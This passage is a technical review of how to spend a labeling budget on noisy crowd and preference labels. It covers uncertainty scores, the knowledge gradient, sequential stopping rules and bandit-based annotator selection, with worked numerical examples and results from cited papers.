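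Ipeirotis and colleagues argue that a model can help find wrong labels even if it learned from them, because a wrong label makes the items around it harder to model, and the model becomes less certain there. On one dataset, model-uncertainty scores clustered around zero for correctly labeled items and were much higher on average for wrongly labeled ones. The researchers call this effect self-healing.

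To isolate it, they compared the ordinary score with two variants. The cross-validated variant split the items into ten parts and scored each part with a forest trained on the other nine, so no forest scored items it had been trained on. The oracle variant scored the items with a forest trained on perfectly correct labels. Both variants did clearly worse than the ordinary score in label quality and the accuracy of the trained model. The oracle variant kept choosing the same few items because new votes never changed its scores.

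How random forests train probably explains part of the difference. Each tree trains on a random sample that leaves out about a third of the items. If an item's label is wrong, trees trained on that item tend to repeat the label, while the others tend to predict from similar items, which pulls the average toward 0.5. In a cross-validated forest, no tree trains on the item being scored, so the forest may confidently predict the correct answer and give the item a low uncertainty score. The prediction could still expose the error, but only if the team compares it with the label.

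Self-healing may be weaker in neural networks. Forhad and Shi (*Deep Active Re-Labeling*, 2026) point out that deep models tend to memorize wrong labels, and a model that has memorized a label is no longer uncertain about it. They look for suspect labels by passing the network's internal features to a separate, simpler classifier. Spending 20% of a fixed budget on relabeling these items produced more accurate models than spending the whole budget on new items. However, their theory assumes that repeated answers from one annotator are independent, which is optimistic when people repeat their mistakes.

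### The experiments of 2008 and 2010

Both papers tested the scores in much the same way. They set aside 30% of each dataset for testing, gave each training item three starting labels, and added two more per round to whichever item the policy ranked first. Each simulated label was correct with probability p = 0.6. They trained a decision tree on each item's majority label and averaged its performance over all rounds.

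| Policy | Mean accuracy, 12 datasets (2008) | Mean AUC, 8 datasets (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Round-robin (evenly spread) | 73.65% | 0.770 |
| Label uncertainty | 76.35% | 0.789 |
| Label uncertainty, corrected for rare answers | – | 0.789 |
| Model uncertainty | 78.77% | 0.809 |
| Combined | 79.46% | 0.823 |
| Combined, corrected for rare answers | – | 0.825 |

Most of the improvement over round-robin came from model uncertainty, but the model-uncertainty score was the least reliable. It did worse than round-robin on two datasets in the 2008 paper and one in the 2010 paper. The combined score beat round-robin on every dataset in both papers.

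These averages are for very noisy labels. At p = 0.8, in the one example that both papers plot, the combined score still improved the labels fastest, but model uncertainty alone no longer beat round-robin. Agreement rates on preference data mostly suggest a p between these two values, so relying on model uncertainty alone would be risky.

Ipeirotis and colleagues also tried two refinements. Soft labels, which keep the split between votes, gave no consistent benefit when the policy chose the items, and clearly made results worse on one dataset. Picking items with probability proportional to their score did worse than always picking the highest-scoring item. Many items have low but nonzero scores, and together they received a large share of the votes.

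The experiments used many more votes per item than a preference dataset normally has. The 2010 curves start at 300 labels and run past 4,000. Each item started with three votes, which implies about 100 items with an average of around 40 votes each by the end. The results are good evidence about where to put extra votes on a small, fixed set of items, but weaker evidence for a team that can afford only one or two extra votes on a small share of a large dataset.

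### Real annotators

The simulated annotators were equally accurate on every item and made independent errors, which is not true of real annotators. In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (Totakura, Singh and colleagues, 2026), nine or ten workers labeled each of 3,000 items from three text datasets. On news articles, the workers averaged 74% accuracy with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and all ten gave a wrong answer on 89 articles. If their errors had been independent, there should have been practically no such articles.

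No score based on votes can find an error that everyone makes. With two possible answers, a 10–0 vote has a label-uncertainty score of 0.0005, which puts it at the bottom of the list. But some of the 89 may be errors in the official answers. One is an article about currency traders' views of the dollar, which nine workers labeled business but which is labeled world news in the dataset.

Relabeling still tended to work well with these workers. Totakura and colleagues compared eight policies, and the two that collected several labels per item usually did better than the two that sought the best annotator. On film plots, where workers were right only 56% of the time, one relabeling policy added about four items per round, three of them correctly labeled. It produced a better model than a policy that added about 28 items per round, half of them mislabeled. However, no policy was best on all three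 datasets.

Items also differ in difficulty, and a hard item can need many votes before its label improves. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2022) therefore ranks items by a score that accounts for difficulty and label noise. In simulations with photographs and chest X-rays, relabeling items in this order required substantially fewer labels than relabeling them at random.

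### Applying the scores to comparisons

Many preference datasets have only one label per comparison. Every comparison then has a 1–0 vote and the same label-uncertainty score of 0.25, so the score can't rank them. Until some comparisons have a second label, the ranking has to come from the reward model.

The natural measure for comparisons is the reward margin, the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The model gives a label a 90% probability of being right at a margin of 2.2 and 10% at −2.2. Both margins have a model-uncertainty score of 0.1, so that score doesn't separate labels the model rates as probably right from those it rates as probably wrong. It therefore makes more sense to rank comparisons by margin, lowest first, which puts the labels with the highest predicted probability of being wrong at the top.

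Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test on preference data in *RLTHF*. They had a language model label every comparison and trained a reward model on those labels. They ranked the training comparisons by the reward model's margin, reversed the labels with the most negative margins without human review, and sent other suspect comparisons to humans, repeating the process over several rounds. On HH-RLHF, human labels on 6% of the comparisons raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen comparisons raised it by only about one percentage point.

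Besides choosing which comparisons people should label, Xu and colleagues repeated each human label four times in the training data and left out comparisons with doubtful machine labels. When the method started from a weaker language model's labels, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 87.7% over five rounds. Without these two steps, it reached only 75.8%, despite the human labels. Apparently, a few corrected labels can have little effect when many wrong ones remain.

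The test also made errors easier to find than usual. Xu and colleagues first trained a reward model on the original human labels and reversed the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that disagreed with its predictions. They treated the resulting labels as correct, so the simulated humans never contradicted that reward model. Real annotators would contradict it often and would introduce new errors in some of the low-margin comparisons.

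A low margin is a reason to collect another label, but it doesn't prove that the first is wrong. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) averaged the margins of eight reward models trained on the same dataset and treated the lowest 10–40% as errors. On HH-RLHF, removing these comparisons led to a better assistant than leaving the data unchanged, while reversing their labels led to a worse one. They also examined a sample flagged instead by a vote among public reward models, and found that some labels were correct and many prompts were too vague to produce good responses. Relabeling can keep correct labels from being deleted, but it can't fix a vague prompt.

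Margins also reflect the reward model's biases. In Wu's label-swapping experiments, the correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. A team that ranks comparisons with a badly corrupted model may therefore recheck the ones where the annotator preferred the shorter response. Liu and colleagues' search reduces this risk because it starts from the model's mistakes on human-verified comparisons.

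### Noticing when a policy is stuck

Any of these policies can keep returning to the same few items. Selecting by the label-uncertainty score does this when people really disagree, and that case needs its own stopping rule. If a comparison divides annotators evenly, its score averages around 0.25 no matter how many votes it receives, well above the 0.0625 of a 3–0 vote. Uncertainty alone doesn't show whether another vote is likely to change anything, which the knowledge gradient is meant to estimate.

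The simplest warning sign is the distribution of votes. A team can track what share of its extra labels went to the most-labeled 1% of comparisons, and whether that share is growing. It can also track how often extra votes change the majority. At p = 0.7, two more votes on a 2–1 comparison should reverse the majority about 21% of the time. A much lower rate suggests the policy is adding votes to comparisons where the lead is already too large to overturn.

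Neither check reveals errors among the comparisons not selected by the policy. To look for these errors, the team can set aside a small part of the budget for fresh votes on randomly chosen unanimous comparisons, preferably from a different group of annotators. At p = 0.7, a new vote should contradict a 3–0 majority about a third of the time. If new votes contradict it much more often, the first group may share a mistake, or the two groups may have different preferences.

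## Valuing the next label with the knowledge gradient

A comparison that divides annotators evenly is as uncertain as possible, but the hundredth vote on it is much less useful than the third. In *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling*, Chen, Lin and Zhou (2015) therefore rank items in crowdsourced classification by how much the next label should improve the accuracy of the final labels. The central idea first appeared in *Optimistic Knowledge Gradient Policy for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowdsourcing* (2013).

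### Labeling as a series of decisions

Chen and colleagues start with the same prior as the label-uncertainty score, under which every value of θ, the share of annotators who would call an item positive, is equally likely. For a comparison, θ would be the share who prefer the first response. They assume that the correct label is the one most annotators would give.

The team buys one label at a time, sees the answer, and then picks the next item. When the budget runs out, it gives every item its majority label. After a positive and b negative votes, the chance that an item's majority label is correct is one minus its label-uncertainty score:

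$$A(a,b) = 1 - S_{LU}(a,b)$$

The sum of A over all items is the expected number of correct labels. Each new vote changes A for only one item, so the final sum is the starting sum plus the gain from each vote. This makes the problem a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. The vote counts are the state, choosing an item is the action, and the gain in expected accuracy is the reward.

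The prior, or starting belief about θ, is essential. Chen and colleagues show why with three items whose votes so far are (+,+), (+,−) and (+). One label remains, and a coin toss breaks ties. Another vote on the (+,+) item can't change its majority, so the last label should go to one of the other two.

Suppose 60% of annotators would call the (+,−) item positive and 20% would call the (+) item positive. The current answer for the (+) item is wrong. The next label on it has an 80% chance of being negative, which would turn the wrong answer into a coin toss, so the expected gain is 0.4. The expected gain from a label on the (+,−) item is only 0.1. If the shares are instead 90% and 80%, a label on the (+,−) item gains 0.4 on average, while a label on the (+) item loses 0.1 because it may turn a right answer into a coin toss. The better choice depends on θ, which the team doesn't know. With a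 prior, the team can average over the possible values of θ and choose the item with the highest expected gain.

A rough prior is usually good enough. In simulations, a uniform prior, which treats all values of θ as equally likely, worked about as well as the true distribution except when one answer was rare. When 80% of votes were positive on average, the uniform prior performed as well only with at least 16 labels per item. Randomizing the order of the two responses should prevent this imbalance in preference data.

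Given a prior, dynamic programming finds the best policy exactly by working backward. It finds the best choice for every possible set of vote counts with one label left, then with two left, and so on. This soon becomes infeasible as the number of items and labels grows. With three items, there are 3,003 possible sets of vote counts after 10 labels, but with 50 items there are about 4.5 × 10⁵⁸ after 100.

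### Looking one label ahead

The knowledge gradient avoids this by looking only one label ahead. It is the gain if the next vote is positive and the gain if it is negative, each weighted by its probability:

$$KG(a,b) = \frac{a+1}{a+b+2}\big[A(a+1,b) - A(a,b)\big] + \frac{b+1}{a+b+2}\big[A(a,b+1) - A(a,b)\big]$$

The rule buys a label for the item with the highest value. For the three items, starting from a uniform prior, it gives:

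| Votes so far | Chance the answer is right | After another + | After a − | Chance of another + | Knowledge gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+,+) | 0.875 | 0.9375 | 0.6875 | 3/4 | 0 |
| (+,−) | 0.5 | 0.6875 | 0.6875 | 1/2 | 0.1875 |
| (+) | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 0 |

The rule picks the (+,−) item, which is the best choice if only one label remains.

The two zeros are exact. For the (+,+) item, a positive vote adds 0.0625 with probability 3/4, and a negative vote subtracts 0.1875 with probability 1/4. These cancel because the team will call the item positive either way, and its confidence in that answer stays the same on average. A label has expected value only if it might lead to a better decision. A negative vote on the (+) item produces a tie, but then both answers are equally likely to be right, so switching gains nothing.

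With a uniform prior, every item with a majority has a knowledge gradient of zero, and only tied items have a positive one. The rule therefore labels every item once, after which all the scores are zero. If it breaks ties between scores by taking the first item on the list, it spends the rest of the budget on that item. If it breaks them at random, it behaves much like random labeling, and in Chen and colleagues' simulations it did only slightly better.

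The knowledge gradient can undervalue a label because it treats each one as the last. Two more votes on the (+) item have a 1 in 6 chance of both being negative. If they are, switching the answer to negative raises its chance of being right from 0.3125 to 0.6875. The two votes together therefore raise the expected chance of a correct answer by 0.0625, even though the first vote alone would not raise it.

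### The optimistic version

Chen and colleagues fix the stall by scoring each item by the better of its two possible outcomes instead of the average. They call this the optimistic knowledge gradient. The three items now score 0.0625, 0.1875 and 0.125. The (+,−) item still comes first, but the other two no longer tie at zero. With m votes for the leading answer and l for the other, the score simplifies to

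$$KG^{+} = \frac{1}{2^{\,m+l+2}} \binom{m+l+1}{m+1}$$

| Votes | Label-uncertainty score | Optimistic knowledge gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1–1 | 0.5 | 0.1875 |
| 5–5 | 0.5 | 0.113 |
| 2–1 | 0.3125 | 0.125 |
| 1–0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 6–4 | 0.27 | 0.081 |
| 3–0 | 0.0625 | 0.031 |

Unlike the label-uncertainty score, this score falls as a tied item accumulates votes, but it falls slowly. An item that remains exactly tied ranks above a 3–0 item until it has about 160 votes, so a team with many contested comparisons would still need to cap the votes per comparison.

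At the start, the rule behaves much like the policy of buying a third label only when the first two disagree. It gives every item one label and then begins buying second labels. If an item's second label disagrees with the first, the item has the highest score and gets a third label next. An item whose labels are split 2–1 then has the same score as an item with one label.

Chen and colleagues prove that the optimistic rule is consistent, meaning that every item eventually gets the correct label if the budget grows without limit. An item's score is always positive but shrinks toward zero as its votes accumulate, so any neglected item eventually has the highest score. Every item therefore gets an unlimited number of votes, and its majority vote converges to the correct label unless θ is exactly 0.5. This guarantee is weak, since spreading labels evenly would also achieve it. Chen and colleagues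 call consistency the minimum for a good policy and rely on experiments to show that theirs is better than the alternatives.

They also tried other ways of weighing the two outcomes. A pessimistic rule, which scores items by the worse outcome, stalls like the plain rule. Rules that give the better outcome extra weight without ignoring the worse one are also consistent, but the fully optimistic rule usually worked better, especially with small budgets.

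### Annotators of differing reliability

So far, the only reason for annotators to disagree is that the item is ambiguous. Chen and colleagues extend the model by giving each annotator a reliability r, the probability of giving the same answer as a fully reliable annotator. The chance of a positive label becomes

$$r\theta + (1-r)(1-\theta)$$

An annotator with r = 1 answers according to θ, one with r = 0.5 answers at random, and one with r = 0 always gives the opposite of a reliable annotator's answer. The rule now chooses an item and an annotator together, and each answer updates the team's beliefs about both.

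The value of the next label is much harder to compute when annotator reliability must also be estimated. A surprising vote could mean that the item is ambiguous or that the annotator is unreliable, so beliefs about the two become linked. Chen and colleagues approximate these beliefs with two separate Beta distributions after every label. Even then, choosing freely among 800 items and 164 annotators takes over 260,000 updates for each label bought. They did not prove that this version is consistent.

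The usual prior for r has a mean of 80%, which amounts to assuming that most annotators are fairly reliable. The model also assumes that annotators judge independently, which a coordinated group of flippers would violate.

### How well it worked

Chen and colleagues first simulated 50 items with equally reliable annotators and budgets of 2 to 20 labels per item. The optimistic rule was the most accurate in most settings. When most items were easy, Ipeirotis and colleagues' corrected label-uncertainty score did equally well. That score is simpler, and a team that already uses it may gain little by switching to the optimistic rule.

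They then used real labels for 800 pairs of sentences. For each pair, ten workers had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, a task called textual entailment. Each policy chose which of these existing labels to reveal. When the policies treated all workers as equally reliable, the optimistic rule and the corrected label-uncertainty score both did well. A more elaborate rule based on the Gittins index, which comes from research on repeated gambles, did slightly better but took about 131 seconds to run for 8,000 labels, compared with 5.5 seconds for the optimistic rule.

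Estimating each worker's reliability helped much more. With this addition, the optimistic rule reached 92.05% accuracy using 3,200 labels, or 40% of those available. Accuracy then fell slightly as the rule used more labels. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to the fixed dataset, which left the rule with fewer and fewer unused labels to choose from.

### How close to the best possible policy

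These experiments show which rule did best, but not how much better another policy could do. Hu and Frazier (2015), in *Bayes-Optimal Effort Allocation in Crowdsourcing*, calculate an upper limit on what any policy could achieve. Their model also allows for delays, so the team may have to assign a new worker before earlier answers arrive. This makes exact dynamic programming even harder. With time divided into 1,000 steps, four items and 20 workers produce 2.26 × 10¹¹ states.

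To get the limit, they replace the strict budget with a price λ for each label. Each item then becomes a small problem of its own, because the team only has to decide whether another label for that item is worth λ. Let V(λ) be the best expected accuracy on an item, minus the price of its labels. For any λ of zero or more,

$$\text{best possible accuracy} \le \sum_{\text{items}} V(\lambda) + \lambda \times \text{budget}$$

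where accuracy means the expected number of correct labels. The inequality holds because a policy that stays within the budget pays at most λ × budget, and the last term gives all of that back. Hu and Frazier search for the λ that gives the lowest limit.

The same idea gives them a policy. An item's index is the highest price per label, λ, at which its next label is still worth buying, and each new worker goes to the item with the highest index. With two labels left and no delays, the (+) item has a 1 in 3 chance of being tied after its next label, and a second label would then gain 0.1875. The next label is worth buying if (0.1875 − λ)/3 is at least λ, so the index is about 0.047. The plain knowledge gradient is zero because it ignores the second label.

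Hu and Frazier simulated sets of 10, 100 and 1,000 items with 1.2 labels per item. The index policy beat the optimistic rule at every size, most clearly on smaller sets. On the largest set, it came within 0.03% of the best possible accuracy. However, the budget limited how much any policy could gain, because with a uniform prior, one label per item already gives an expected accuracy of 0.75, and the remaining 0.2 labels per item can raise it to only about 0.76.

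The index policy was also the most accurate on the textual-entailment data, where Hu and Frazier used 50 of the 800 items to estimate the prior. A team that can run the extra computation may prefer the index policy, but the optimistic rule is easier to implement and needs only a simple formula for each item.

### Planning for a different goal

Looking ahead can also serve goals other than correct labels. In *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling*, Mittal, Ma and colleagues (2025) choose batches of inputs to label in order to measure how well an existing model performs. They simulate the labels a batch might receive, update their beliefs as if those labels were real, and check how much uncertainty about the model's performance would remain. They then adjust the batch to reduce that uncertainty.

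In tests on simulated data and hospital records, with starting labels that covered only a small part of the population, planning one batch ahead gave better estimates than picking the most uncertain inputs. Picking the most uncertain inputs sometimes did worse than picking at random. Such inputs may be too rare to affect the model's overall performance, and several from the same region may provide nearly the same information.

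A team could use this approach to choose comparisons for testing a reward model. It is less suited to building the training set, since Mittal and colleagues leave improving the model for future work. They also found that deep learning methods often have difficulty keeping uncertainty estimates accurate as labels accumulate, and they tested neural networks on only a toy problem.

Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, study how to find the best k items in a pool, such as the strongest of several language models. Their method combines thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings with pairwise comparisons. Each item has a hidden quality, and larger gaps in quality make comparisons more predictable, much as in the Bradley-Terry model. A comparison can therefore change beliefs about items that were not compared, whereas Chen and colleagues' main model treats every item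 separately.

The knowledge gradient also stalls here, because one yes-or-no answer can move the quality estimates only by a limited amount. Once the current top k have a large enough lead, no single answer can change the selection, so every question scores zero, even if the selection is still far from certain.

Goldberger and Rudi instead favor questions that reduce uncertainty about items near the cutoff, even if the answer can't immediately change the selection. They switch to the knowledge gradient near the end, when little time remains to benefit from planning ahead. In one example, they switched after using 95% of the budget.

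Goldberger and Rudi ran simulations with 10 to 160 items and measured the loss, meaning the total quality of the true best k minus that of the k selected. The budget could pay for four ratings per item, and a comparison cost two or three times as much as a rating. One competing method used the knowledge gradient but switched to Goldberger and Rudi's rule whenever it stalled. It still had a higher loss than their rule alone in 23 of 24 settings, by more than 30% in 16 of them. Stalling is therefore only part of the problem. Even when the knowledge gradient scores one question well above the rest, that question can help now but provide little information for later choices.

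In the settings tested with more than one budget, the knowledge gradient did at least as well with a budget of only one rating per item, but it fell further behind as the budget grew.

Goldberger and Rudi also tested what happens when answers arrive in batches, as they often do in real labeling projects. Splitting the budget into 32 rounds raised the loss by 5–8% compared with choosing one question at a time. With only four rounds, it rose by 31–145%. The tests used only simulated evaluators, and picking a few winners is a different task from training a reward model, which has to score responses that no one has compared. Still, the results suggest that a team loses much of the benefit of an adaptive policy if it can update its choices only a few times.

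### Correct labels or a better model

For preference data, Chen and colleagues' method is limited mainly by its objective, which is to correctly label as many items in a fixed set as possible. They contrast this with active learning, where the goal is to train a good model from few labels. Like Hu and Frazier, they judge policies only by label accuracy and train no model on the resulting labels.

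Their objective gives every correct label the same value. A reward model may learn almost nothing from a corrected label on a comparison it already ranks correctly by a wide margin, and much more from a corrected label on a comparison it currently gets wrong. The knowledge gradient treats these comparisons alike if they have the same votes.

The optimistic rule can also direct votes away from the comparisons that most need protection from label errors. Chen and colleagues simulated 21 items with θ evenly spaced from 0 to 1. With an average of only five labels per item, the rule gave fewer votes to items with θ at 0.45 or 0.5 than to somewhat clearer ones at 0.35, 0.4 or 0.6. This makes sense if the goal is to get as many labels right as possible, because clearer items need fewer votes. But teams often choose near-ties because they are informative, and in Wu's experiment, swapping the near-ties'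 labels did the most damage. With 50 labels per item, the item at exactly 0.5 got the most votes, although it had no true majority to find.

The objective depends only on the majority answer, so further votes have little value under it once the winner is clear. A team training on soft labels may still want to know whether annotators are split 60–40 or 90–10.

Chen and colleagues suggest extending the method to predict θ from an item's features using logistic regression, so that a vote on one item also changes beliefs about similar items. This would bring the method closer to reward modeling. If the features describe the difference between two responses, the result is a Bradley-Terry model with a linear score. They did not test this extension, and it is still designed to label the given items correctly, not to predict well on new ones.

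The fixed set is also a problem when new comparisons are cheap. With a uniform prior, the first label on a new item raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.5 to 0.75, a larger gain than any repeat label gives. So if new items were free and unlimited, the knowledge gradient would always lead to single labeling, whatever model the team planned to train. Yet Sheng and colleagues' decision trees sometimes did better with repeats even when items were free.

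## Stopping rules and bandit methods

A team using the knowledge gradient compares all its items before buying each label. A stopping rule is simpler because it applies to one item at a time. The team keeps asking new annotators about the item until the votes are clear enough. Bandit methods add another choice, such as which annotator to ask or which responses to compare.

### Asking until one answer leads

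The basic rule is to keep buying labels until one answer leads by m votes. As before, suppose every label is independently correct with probability p and both answers are equally common. Only the majority's lead then matters, and it is always m when the team stops, so the accuracy of the final label is

$$q = \frac{p^m}{p^m + (1-p)^m}$$

The average number of labels depends on how fast the lead grows. Each label moves the vote toward the right answer by 2p − 1 on average. The right answer finishes m votes ahead with probability q and m votes behind with probability 1 − q, so its average final lead is m(2q − 1). Dividing this distance by the speed gives

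$$\text{average labels} = \frac{m(2q-1)}{2p-1}$$

Suppose each label is independently correct with probability p = 0.7. Stopping when one answer leads by two votes gives an accuracy of 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 0.845 and takes 2 × 0.690/0.4 = 3.45 labels on average. A fixed panel of five has a correct majority when at least three labels are correct, which has probability 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 = 0.837. Requiring a lead of three votes raises accuracy to 0.343/0.370 = 0.927 and takes 6.41 labels on average. A fixed panel would need 13 labels to reach that accuracy.

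| Accuracy of one label (p) | Lead of two | Lead of three | Fixed panel of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.599 for 3.96 labels | 0.646 for 8.77 labels | 0.593 |
| 0.70 | 0.845 for 3.45 labels | 0.927 for 6.41 labels | 0.837 |
| 0.90 | 0.988 for 2.44 labels | 0.999 for 3.74 labels | 0.991 |

Much of the saving comes from skipping votes that can't change the result. A team that stops a panel of five as soon as three members agree, as in Lin and colleagues' j/k relabeling, gets the same accuracy of 0.837 with an average of 3.89 labels instead of five. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) similarly stops collecting votes from language models once the winner is certain.

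The lead rule is a special case of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald introduced in 1945. In the general test, each label adds log(p/(1 − p)) to the score of the answer it supports, where p is the probability that the annotator is right, and the team stops when the scores differ by enough. A label from an annotator who is right 90% of the time counts 2.6 times as much as one from an annotator who is right 70% of the time. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) uses these scores with language models as the labelers, stopping when either answer is probable enough.

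Voting works best when single answers are reliable. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the lead rule in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* to check each move a language model made in a puzzle with over a million moves, and the model finished without a mistake. Requiring one more vote of lead divides the odds of an error by p/(1 − p). This factor is 99 when p = 0.99, but only 2.3 when p = 0.7, which is closer to the agreement rates on preference data.

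How large a lead to require depends on how harmful a wrong label is. Li, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing*, minimize the chance of a wrong answer plus a fixed charge for each label. At p = 0.7, going from a single label to a lead of two takes about 17 extra labels for each error prevented, and going from a lead of two to a lead of three takes about 36.

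When new items are free, labeling each item once is better than buying repeat labels, even with an efficient stopping rule. By the (2q − 1)² measure, stopping when one answer leads by two votes yields 0.138 perfect labels per label bought at p = 0.7, compared with 0.160 for single labeling. However, this rule lowers the break-even cost ratio ρ to 0.24, from 0.40 for buying a third label only after a disagreement.

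### When items differ in difficulty

Stopping at a fixed lead makes sense only if all items are about equally hard, so that a 5–3 vote is as convincing as a 2–0 vote. If difficulty varies, the 5–3 vote suggests a hard item. If every answer rate is equally likely beforehand, as in the label-uncertainty score, the majority is wrong with probability 0.25 at 5–3 and 0.125 at 2–0.

The required lead should therefore grow at first as votes accumulate. Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *How Many Workers to Ask?*, stop after n votes if

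$$\text{lead} \ge C\sqrt{n} - Dn$$

The rule uses a square root because chance alone produces a lead of roughly √n on an evenly split item. A larger C improves accuracy but requires more labels. The second term saves money by accepting more errors on the hardest items. It also caps the number of votes, since the required lead reaches zero after (C/D)² votes. With C = 1.5 and D = 0.2, for example, the required lead rises from 2.2 after four votes to 2.8 after 14, then falls to zero by the 57th.

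On the textual-entailment data that Chen and colleagues used, the rule needed only about six labels per pair to reach about the same 11% error rate as a majority vote of all ten. Chen and colleagues did better with fewer labels by also estimating each worker's reliability.

Knowing who is reliable matters most on hard items. Abraham and colleagues examined 250,000 answers from Microsoft's internal crowdsourcing platform. On the easiest ninth of the items, the worst ninth of workers made errors only 4 percentage points more often than the best ninth, but on the hardest items the difference was 50 points. They therefore gave good workers more weight as the votes on an item accumulated, which improved results in simulations. (They took each item's majority answer as correct, so the analysis can't detect errors that most workers share.)

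### Treating annotators as slot machines

The multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, is a standard model of learning by trial. Each machine, or arm, pays out at an unknown rate, and the player must divide a limited number of pulls between learning the rates and using the arm that looks best. In labeling, an arm can be an item with an unknown split of opinion or an annotator with an unknown accuracy. Unlike a slot machine's payout, a label doesn't immediately show whether the arm was a good choice.

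*Adaptive Crowdsourcing Algorithms for the Bandit Survey Problem* (Abraham, Alonso and colleagues, 2013) studies a single question that a team can put to several crowds. A crowd might be a group of workers or a particular wording of the question. Every crowd's most common answer is the correct one, but some crowds give it more reliably. The team picks a crowd, gets one answer from it, and repeats until a stopping rule ends the process.

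A crowd's usefulness depends on its gap, the difference between the shares of its two most common answers. With two possible answers, the gap is 2p − 1, where p is the share of the more common answer. The number of labels needed is roughly proportional to 1/gap², so a crowd with p = 0.55 needs about 16 times as many labels as one with p = 0.7.

The first algorithm scores each crowd by its observed gap plus an uncertainty bonus of 1/√n after n answers, and sends the next question to the crowd with the highest score. A crowd that has voted 7–3 scores 0.4 + 0.32 = 0.72, while one that has voted 2–1 scores 0.33 + 0.58 = 0.91, so the second crowd gets the next question. If prices differ, the algorithm divides each score by the square root of the crowd's price. The second algorithm, based on Thompson sampling, draws a plausible gap at random for each crowd and sends the question to the crowd with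 the largest draw.

They prove that, when all crowds charge the same price, the first algorithm costs little more than always asking the best crowd. The extra cost grows only with the logarithm of the maximum number of labels. Choosing among k crowds in fixed proportions can cost about k times as much as using the best one.

In simulations with three crowds, the best crowd had a gap of 0.3. When the other two guessed at random, the first algorithm cost 60–70% as much as choosing crowds at random, and Thompson sampling cost about 40% as much. When the other two had gaps of 0.2, the first algorithm cost 90–100% as much as random choice, and Thompson sampling cost 80–90% as much.

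These savings would be hard to get on a single comparison. Telling a gap of 0.3 from a gap of 0.2 takes on the order of 100 labels, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference between the two gaps. A team buying three or four labels per comparison has to learn about annotators across many comparisons.

Abraham and colleagues' 2014 paper does this with a similar score, which adds 1/√n to the share of a worker's n past items on which the worker agreed with the final answer. In simulations based on real workers' accuracy, asking the highest-scoring worker cut the cost per item by 35–50% compared with asking random workers, at the same error rate. But the workers being scored also help decide the final answer, so, as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge, a group that shares a mistake could earn high scores and then get more of the work.

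Rangi and Franceschetti (2018), in *Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms for Crowdsourcing Systems with Online Estimation of Workers' Ability*, add a total budget, a price for each worker and a limit on how many labels each will provide. Their algorithm, B-KUBE, first tries every worker once. Before buying each later label, it ranks workers by estimated value per dollar, with a bonus for uncertainty, and plans how to spend the remaining budget from the top of the ranking down. It then picks the next worker at random, with probability proportional to the number of labels planned for each. If the plan has 60 labels from one worker and 20 from another, the first gets the next item with probability 0.75.

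They prove that the value lost by not knowing the workers in advance grows only with the logarithm of the budget. No algorithm can achieve slower growth, although the constant factor is large when workers offer similar value for money. Their labeling model assumes that one worker can answer the same question repeatedly with independent errors, which is unrealistic for people.

### How much adaptivity can save

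Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, reached a surprising conclusion: choosing items adaptively offers no significant advantage over a good fixed plan. They assume that all items are equally hard, and that annotators differ in accuracy but can't be recognized and hired again. Let w be the average of (2p − 1)² over annotators. To bring the error rate down to ε, the labels needed per item grow in proportion to

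$$\frac{1}{w}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

This holds for the best fixed plan and for the best adaptive policy, if both are evaluated under the least favorable mix of annotators.

The fixed plan assigns items to annotators at random, with the same number of labels for every item. An algorithm then estimates each annotator's reliability from agreement with others, weights the votes accordingly, and repeats both steps. Simple majority voting does worse. When most annotators guess, it needs labels in proportion to 1/w², where w measures the crowd's reliability. In a test with 28 workers judging which of two colors was closer to a third, w was about 0.175, the same as if every worker were right 71% of the time. The algorithm began to beat majority voting at about eight labels per item.

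Adaptive labeling helps little here because no item inherently needs more labels than another. Mixed votes on an item come from unlucky draws or unreliable annotators, and a new annotator is as reliable on that item as on any other. The team also can't use what it learns about which annotators are good, since annotators never return.

The bound describes only how the number of labels needed grows and ignores constant factors, so it is consistent with the savings from the lead rule. At p = 0.7, the lead rule needs about half as many labels as a fixed panel to reach 0.927 accuracy. For very small error rates, the saving approaches three quarters. Savings of this size would matter a great deal to a team paying for labels.

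Karger and colleagues also give an example where adaptivity helps even when all items are equally difficult. Suppose each annotator either always answers correctly or always guesses. The team gives a large group of items to one annotator after another until two annotators agree on every item, then accepts their answers. Two guessers would almost never agree on all items in a group of 100. Adaptivity helps here because the team can identify reliable annotators while it is still collecting labels for the group.

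Adaptivity has more to gain when difficulty varies. In Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, each item has its own θ, the share of fully reliable annotators who would call it positive. The labels needed per item grow in proportion to

$$\text{adaptive: } \frac{1}{w}\,\text{average}\!\left[\frac{1}{(2\theta-1)^2}\right]\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \qquad \text{fixed: } \frac{1}{w}\,\max\!\left[\frac{1}{(2\theta-1)^2}\right]\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

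A fixed plan has to give every item as many labels as the hardest one needs, while an adaptive policy can give easier items fewer. Suppose reliable annotators split 100–0 on a third of the items, 75–25 on another third and 62.5–37.5 on the rest. The relative numbers of labels needed are 1, 4 and 16, which average 7, so a fixed plan needs 16/7, or about 2.3 times, as many labels as an adaptive one. In a simulation with this mix, the adaptive method reached an error rate of 0.2% with 180 labels per item on average, while a fixed plan needed 360.

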